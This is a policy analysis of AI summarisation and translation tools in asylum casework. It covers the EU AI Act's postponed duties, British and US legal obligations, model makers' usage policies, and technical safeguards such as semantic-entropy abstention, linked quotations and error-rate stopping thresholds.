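Almost none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

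| Duty | Articles | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | 4 | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| Model makers inform those who build on their models | 53 | Applies |
| Classify systems, including the exemption | 6 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy, oversight and other design rules | 8 to 15 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties of providers and deployers, including change of purpose and rights assessments | 16 to 27 | From 2 December 2027 |
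| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 111(2) | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large migration and border databases | 111(1) | By the end of 2030 |

The last two dates come from the Commission's draft. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, says the law applies in part now and will take full effect in 2028.

Article 4, which already applies to every agency, imposes the weakest duty. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. It now requires them to "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. An agency could probably comply by offering a general online course, which would do little to help a caseworker compare a summary with a transcript.

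The delay for older systems also gives agencies an incentive not to improve them. A system already in service when the rules start can continue unchanged, but a significant change to its design makes all the rules apply to it immediately. An agency with a weak translation tool from 2025 might therefore put off replacing it until 2030, even though a newer model would make fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether putting a new model inside the same tool counts as a significant change, and the Commission could usefully clarify this.

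### What model makers must pass on

Under Article 53, the maker of a general-purpose model must give companies and agencies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Annex XII lists the information required, including the model's intended tasks, the maker's usage policy and the maximum length of text the model can handle. The list does not include error rates by language or task, which an asylum agency needs most.

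When an agency turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, report known limitations and "failure modes", and give access for testing. If OpenAI knew that a model often confused "he" and "she" in Persian, it would have to tell the agency.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that excludes asylum work therefore avoids both the provider's duties and the duty to help whoever takes them over. The rule is fair to a company whose customer ignores a clear warning, but it also rewards providers for excluding sensitive uses on paper, which doesn't help the people affected by a misreading.

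Article 25(4) partly fills the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It has no similar exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses, and it applies even to openly released general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the requirement would work for those models, since an agency can download one without contacting its maker.

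### The British position

Britain has no AI statute, so responsibility for the Home Office's tools falls on the department under general public law. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from March 2026, applies that law to both tools. The opinion was written for a campaign group and is not binding, but several of its arguments are strong.

The *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case, is the most relevant to testing. It requires a public body to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs for a decision. The lawyers argue that the Home Office has a heightened version of this duty, which covers the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives. An agency could not meet such a duty by assuming that the model's maker had tested it. The argument is particularly strong for the search tool,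 because the lawyers found no measured error rate for it, only a survey in which 5% of users were not confident in its accuracy.

The lawyers also argue that a decision may be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence or contained a material error of fact. This depends on what else the caseworker read. The lawyers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, but in April 2026 a minister told Parliament that caseworkers must do so, which weakens this part of the opinion. Newer evidence on accuracy strengthens it, because the lawyers had only the pilot's failure rate, and the rate in live use has been higher.

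The Open Rights Group lawyers believe fairness gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used and how, and to see what it wrote. The Home Office could reply that it has never shown claimants a caseworker's private notes, and that claimants already receive the interview record. But the claimant may be the person most likely to notice a mistake, as with a judge's AI summary.

The argument from data protection law is simpler. Personal data must be accurate, and a summary stating that the police beat the claimant, when they beat his brother, is inaccurate personal data. The lawyers conclude that the department breaches the law if it produces inaccurate summaries, fails to explain the tool, or denies people the chance to correct errors. The claim about inaccurate summaries may go too far, because the duty is to take every reasonable step towards accuracy, and a careful agency will still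 make some mistakes. An agency that never shows the summary to the person it describes will find it harder to argue that it met that duty.

The lawyers also cite Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman treatment and requires a rigorous examination of the danger a person would face on return. They note that without a published equality assessment, nobody outside the department can tell whether it considered the effect on different groups.

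### The AI Playbook

The government's AI Playbook sets out ten principles for departments, including knowing the limits of AI, keeping meaningful human control at the right stage, choosing the right tool for the job, being open, and having the right assurance in place. Assurance here means checking that a system works well enough to trust and keeps working that well.

The Playbook is guidance, so a claimant can't sue over a breach alone. The Open Rights Group opinion treats it as a standard that the government set for itself, which courts can consider when they apply the general law. Applying that standard, the lawyers found no public sign that the Home Office had considered whether something other than generative AI could save the same time. An index of the transcript with page numbers might save some of that time without adding new sentences that a caseworker could misinterpret.

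On the assurance principle, they object that the department never published a standard for a good summary. They argue that quality should mean how well the tools identify the facts that matter to a claim. That definition is much closer to a use-specific test, which covers the inputs, languages and consequences of the actual use, than the department's question of whether a summary is useful for orientation. The Playbook includes the right principle but doesn't require a particular test, a minimum score or an outside check.

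### The American rules

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

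The memorandum does not bind independent federal courts, but it reaches the Justice Department's immigration courts as well as the immigration service.

"Principal basis" is a narrower test than the EU's "materially influence". An agency could argue that an asylum decision rests on the interview, and that a model's summary is only an aid to reading it. That argument is much weaker for a machine translation of a written statement when no official has read the original, because the decision then rests on the model's words. An American agency that accepted that the translation was the principal basis for the decision would have to test the translator before using it, which European law does not yet require.

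### What the makers' own policies require

Model makers also set rules in their usage policies, which they revise often. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including migration, law enforcement and legal matters. Google's December 2024 policy has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm individual rights, and its examples include legal matters but not migration.

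Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to decide on parole or sentencing. For legal advice, it requires a qualified professional to review the output and the customer to disclose the use of AI. These two requirements apply only to consumer products, so they might not cover a tool for an agency's own staff. Governments may also negotiate separate terms.

All three policies rely mainly on human review, and none requires customers to measure the error rate first. The Home Office's summary tool would appear to satisfy OpenAI's rule because a caseworker makes every decision. It would still satisfy the rule if the summaries omitted a threat in one in ten cases and the caseworkers never noticed.

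The makers' policies may also add to their legal duties in Europe. A policy that permits migration decisions with human review does not exclude high-risk uses, and under the European Commission's interpretation, human review does not change a use's classification. A company that sold its general chatbot to asylum agencies on such terms could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027. It would then have to meet the provider's duties or take the much cheaper option of clearly prohibiting the use.

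### Whether makers should carry more of the duty

The argument for leaving responsibility with agencies is that only they know how the model is used. Its maker does not know which languages the claimants speak, how long the interviews are, or that the date of a police visit may decide a case. The maker cannot see the transcripts, and most people would not want it to. An agency also chooses how much its staff rely on the tool. If managers set targets that leave staff no time to read the interview, the maker is not at fault for the resulting errors.

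The argument for holding makers responsible is that they know roughly how much Tigrinya was in the training data, which complaints other customers have made, and when an update has changed the model's behaviour. They can also test once for everybody. If 27 national asylum agencies each spent 200 hours checking the same model's Tigrinya, they would spend 5,400 hours learning much the same thing. Maham and Küspert warned that a fault in the underlying model can spread to thousands of applications, and that few of their owners can correct it.

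These arguments mostly concern different kinds of knowledge, so they support dividing the work between the model's maker and the agency using it. The maker could reasonably be required to publish results for each language it claims to support, disclose known faults, warn customers before changing a model and keep the old version available while they retest. The agency would still have to test summaries of its own interviews, because good results on general Tigrinya text don't show that the model's summary will include the threat on page 31 of an interview.

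A maker could object that it has little to gain from serving asylum agencies, which bring in a small part of its revenue and a large part of its bad publicity. If the duties grew heavy, it might refuse to serve the agencies, some of which would then turn to openly released models and lose whatever help a supplier would have given them. This is a good reason to limit makers' duties to information they mostly have already, but a weaker reason to let them avoid even those duties by adding a sentence to their terms of use.

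Agencies can use contracts to set requirements that the law does not yet impose. A large interior ministry can require a supplier to disclose error rates by language, give notice of updates and allow access for testing, and can refuse to buy from one that won't. A small tribunal lacks the bargaining power to do this unless it buys jointly with others.

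## Limits built into the system and the procedure

A supplier's warning that its model is weak in Tigrinya protects people only if something stops caseworkers from using the model on Tigrinya interviews. An agency can build such limits into the software or into the procedure for using it.

### Permitted tasks and languages

The simplest limit is a list of the tasks and languages for which the model has passed a use-specific test. The software reads the interview language from the case file. If that language is not on the list, the software offers no summary and the caseworker works from the transcript alone.

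The list should also name the model version and the prompt. Open Rights Group pointed out in January 2026 that Microsoft regularly replaces the models on its cloud service, so a tool's behaviour may change without the Home Office knowing.

Britain's immigration tribunals already restrict tasks by telling judges not to use Copilot for analysis. That rule is hard to enforce in a chat window, where a judge can type any request, and would be easier to enforce with a button that runs one fixed prompt. New tasks also need their own tests. In March 2026 Norris said the Home Office was working on an assistant for writing asylum letters. Such a tool has to explain why a claim fails, and good results on summaries would be weak evidence that it can do this well.

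The main evidence for language lists is the wide gaps between languages in translation tests. A list doesn't address errors within a permitted use, and it depends on accurate labels. If the case file gives the language only as "Kurdish", the software can't determine whether the results for Sorani or for Kurmanji apply.

### Quotations instead of a summary

A model could also pick out sentences from the transcript without rewriting them. Software without AI would then copy those sentences and link each one to its page. The same software could check that every quotation matches the transcript letter for letter.

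The lawyers who advised Open Rights Group suggested something similar, an index of the paragraphs where an applicant describes torture. They also asked why caseworkers need an AI search tool when most software has a "find" function, and suggested that the Home Office add more subheadings to its dense country notes. Subheadings would help everyone, but the find function is a weaker substitute for AI search because a search for "police" misses a paragraph about "the security forces".

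Copying whole sentences rules out several errors in the invented summary of the teacher's testimony. The word "armed" could not appear, the beating could not move from the brother to the teacher, and "I think" would stay in the sentence about military intelligence. The software should also copy the interviewer's question, because many answers are just "yes".

The model may still omit the threat when it selects passages to quote. It may also select a misleading part of the story, such as the police releasing a man, but leave out that he secured his release by promising to inform on his friends. If the interpreter mistakenly said "tax office", the quotation will repeat the mistake.

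There is little direct evidence that links lead to better checking. In the pilot, some Home Office caseworkers complained that the summaries had no references, and the department said it could revisit that choice. But the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it. This danger is greatest when a model writes its own sentence and attaches a link to it.

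### Abstaining when the answers differ

Abstention means the system refuses to answer, or refers the question to a person, when its output is likely to be unreliable. One way to decide when to abstain is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that compares the meanings of the answers, not their wording.

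The system first collects several answers, ten in most of their experiments. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Finally, it calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The result is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they diverge.

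Suppose a model reads the teacher's original Spanish testimony and answers four questions ten times each.

| Question | Answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the police beat in May? | His brother 6, the teacher 3, both 1 | 0.90 |
| Who left the country? | The teacher 5, the cousin 5 | 0.69 |
| What did he do in April? | Spoke at the strike 10 | 0 |
| Who sent the summons? | The tax office 10 | 0 |

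The first figure is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1). If the agency set a cut-off of 0.5, the system would decline to answer the first two questions and show the caseworker the passages. The second refusal is useful even though the model made no error, because the Spanish is ambiguous. As *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes, high semantic entropy signals uncertainty but doesn't identify the cause, so someone has to read the passage.

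The last answer is wrong, since *fiscalía* means the prosecutor's office. But all ten answers fall into one group, so p = 1 and ln 1 = 0. The wrong answer therefore gets the same score as the correct one above it, and no cut-off can separate them.

Farquhar and colleagues found that, on average, the method had a 79% chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 69% for a method based on exact wording and 50% for guessing. They tested mostly small models from 2023. They also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models that could see them made too few mistakes to study. An asylum summariser always has the transcript, so these figures don't apply directly to it.

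To check longer texts, researchers split GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim. Applied to an asylum summary, this method would miss a threat that the summary left out, because there would be no claim to turn into a question. An agency could avoid that problem by using a fixed list of questions for every transcript, including "Did anyone threaten the claimant?"

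The grouping step can also go wrong. In one example, the system treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a version for many languages that converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. This version might well group "They beat my brother" with "my brother beat them", despite their different meanings.

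Computing time is a smaller problem. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers, and proposes an estimate that requires less computation. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but comparing them takes none of a caseworker's time.

### Errors that repeat

Later results suggest that *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* is too optimistic in describing semantic entropy as ready for use as a "safety gate" in clinics.

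Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that semantic entropy can't detect.

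When one model was consistently wrong on a question, a second model consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector that also used the second model's internal calculations, which raised its scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.93. The detector must be trained on examples of right and wrong answers, which an agency could take from its own tests. But two models probably share more mistakes on a Pashto kinship term than on trivia, because the term is rare in both models' training data.

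Step-by-step reasoning can make a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On hard science questions, for example, the chance rose from 61% to 74% for the larger model. But the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. These were mathematics and multiple-choice problems, so the figures may not hold for testimony. Still, an agency that moves to a reasoning model should expect fewer errors, but also that comparing repeated answers will be less likely to reveal those that remain.

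### Showing the claimant the output

The man who received the summons is the person most likely to notice that "tax office" is an error. Under this limit, the agency tells him that a model prepared an index of his interview, has an interpreter read the index to him, and gives him time to correct it before anyone decides his claim.

In reply to a freedom of information request, the Home Office said it does not inform claimants about the summary because it is an additional aid that does not replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript. The lawyers advising Open Rights Group saw no sensible justification for keeping claimants uninformed. They added that disclosure would let outsiders assess the tool's accuracy, and that corrections from thousands of claimants would reveal far more than the 203 summaries that specialists checked.

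Claimants won't catch every error, because they may not know which facts matter in law. The missing threat, for example, could pass unnoticed. If the interpreter from the interview also reads the index aloud, he may repeat his own mistake, so the agency should use a different interpreter. The tribunal treated the Iraqi Kurdish woman's silence as agreement, and the agency should not do the same. The recording shows what claimants first said, so officials who worry that claimants could use the corrections to improve their stories can compare the two.

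### A translator for the passages that matter

Having a qualified translator check every interview would be expensive. Under a cheaper rule, the caseworker would mark the passages that count against the claimant before refusing a claim, and a translator who was not at the interview would listen to those passages on the recording. If the caseworker wanted to refuse the teacher because a tax summons is not persecution, the translator would hear *fiscalía* and correct the record.

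This check misses any passage that nobody marks. Verfassungsblog suggests using multilingual AI to look for translation errors, which would catch some of what the check misses. Software could translate the whole recording and flag places where its version differs from the interpreter's. It would be least reliable in languages with little training data, and it would miss any mistake that the interpreter also made.

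### Logs that an appeal can use

A log helps people find errors later, but it doesn't prevent them. It should keep the transcript, the model version, the prompt, the output, any abstentions, the claimant's corrections and the pages that the caseworker opened. The Open Rights Group lawyers want such an audit trail, along with technical measures that make caseworkers view the source text.

Suppose a refusal letter states that the teacher never mentioned a threat. The log shows that the threat is on page 31, that the model left it out and that the caseworker never opened that page. The teacher's lawyer could show this to a judge in minutes, and the agency could search for other claims processed with the same prompt. But a log can't show whether someone who opened a page read it, and it doesn't help a claimant whose lawyer can't obtain it.

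### When to stop

A stopping threshold is an error rate at which the agency switches the tool off. The agency has to set it in advance, or managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The Home Office pilot applied a strict version to individual cases by withdrawing every summary that a specialist found faulty.

For live use, specialists might check 50 randomly chosen summaries in each major language every month and stop the tool for that language if four or more contain a material error. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of stopping the tool in a given month would be only about 2%. If the rate rose to 10%, the chance would be 75% in the first month and 94% within two. However, the rule would allow a steady error rate of 2%, which means a material error for one claimant in 50. It also can't help people whose claims the agency decided before the tool was stopped.

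A threshold based on the pilot's 9% failure rate would probably have stopped the Home Office's summary tool in its first months, since even the rate of confirmed failures in live use was well above 9%. The department could dispute the comparison because the marking standard had changed, so an agency should set the standard and the threshold together.

### The asylum summariser, rebuilt

A version of the British tool with all these limits would work only in languages in which it had passed testing. It would answer a fixed list of questions with linked quotations, and give no answer when repeated attempts at a question produced different answers. The claimant would check the result, and a translator would check the passages that counted against the claim.

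The table shows the estimated working time for a 50-page interview. The 72-minute and 49-minute figures come from the pilot, and the others are assumptions.

| Minutes per claim | No tool | Current tool | Rebuilt tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker reads the transcript and looks up details | 72 | 49 | 60 |
| Caseworker resolves abstentions | – | – | 6 |
| Caseworker considers corrections | – | – | 5 |
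| Interpreter reads the index to the claimant | – | – | 20 |
| Translator checks key passages | – | – | 15 |
| Specialists check a monthly sample | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 107 |

The 60 minutes allow for one complete reading, plus eight minutes to look up details through the links. The caseworker spends 71 minutes in total, so almost none of the 23-minute saving remains. Other staff spend another 36 minutes.

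Some of that time would be worth spending even without AI, because human interpreters also make mistakes that claimants could correct. Without the claimant's corrections and the translator's check, the process takes 67 minutes with the rebuilt tool, five fewer than with no tool.

The full version adds 35 minutes to a claim, or about £23 if staff time costs £40 an hour. The Open Rights Group lawyers cite a report in The Times that an asylum appeal costs around £4,000. At that rate, the changes would pay for themselves if they prevented one appeal in about 170 claims. Nobody knows whether they would, but there seems to be room for improvement. London Business News' *UK asylum bedlam* reports that 22% of people who challenge a refusal receive refugee status because the Home Office withdraws its decision before the hearing.

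### Objections to tight limits

The lawyers themselves observe that if caseworkers have to check every summary against all the source text, it is hard to see how the tool would make them more efficient. The table mostly supports this. An agency that wants only speed has little reason to build the limited version. An agency building it would have to want better decisions and test whether the tool produces them.

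Delay is a more serious objection because it harms the people the limits protect. The Justice Gap's *Report warns that government does ‘not have a grip’* quotes the chair of a parliamentary committee, who said the Home Office leaves asylum seekers "in limbo". If the correction stage added a week to every claim, it would add 72 weeks of waiting across 72 claims, about as long as one appeal takes. To save as much waiting time as it adds, the stage would have to prevent one appeal in every 72 claims, a far higher rate than the 22 wrong outcomes in 10,000 in the earlier illustration. The agency can avoid most of this delay by sending out the index soon after the interview, while the claim is waiting for a decision anyway, but only if it has enough interpreters.

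Restrictions may also push staff towards unapproved tools such as ChatGPT, which some British caseworkers have already used. An agency can block those sites on work computers but not on private phones. Staff will be most tempted when the approved tool does not cover the language of a claim, so managers should allow more time for those claims.

### A ban or controlled use

In Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, the campaigner Sara Alsherif called for "an immediate ban" on both British tools and argued there are many other ways to clear the backlog and improve decisions. In its January paper, the group recommended spending the money on training and more staff.

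In their June briefing, Alsherif and Deen were more open to future use. They asked the government to suspend the tools, publish the assessments, provide remedies for people already affected, and consult outside groups before using AI in the asylum system again. In October 2026, Electronic Immigration Network reported a renewed call for suspension.

The group's own lawyers don't think the law requires a permanent ban. In their view, AI can be compatible with the prohibition of torture and inhuman treatment if there are proper safeguards and a person actually makes the decision. They also think summaries are useful to a judge managing a case with long correspondence, because the parties can correct misunderstandings at a hearing.

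The *Verfassungsblog* article on "real risk" takes a similar position under the heading "Support, not Substitution". It expresses doubt that AI is suitable for judging whether someone faces persecution. For any use in asylum decisions, it calls for a clear legal basis, published documentation, independent validation and safeguards against automation bias. It is more optimistic about tools that prompt officials to reconsider a decision or help claimants' lawyers find similar cases.

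The Home Office considers its current use of OpenAI-based asylum tools already controlled. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department said that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation and that it will publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that it will inspect the tools.

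The case for suspending the current summary tool is stronger than the case for a permanent ban. Based on the pilot's figures, a suspension would lose the department work equivalent to that of about 23 full-time staff. That is a modest loss while the department tests the summaries for omissions and adds links to the transcript. A permanent ban would also rule out uses such as searching recordings for interpreters' mistakes, which would give claimants an extra chance to correct the record.
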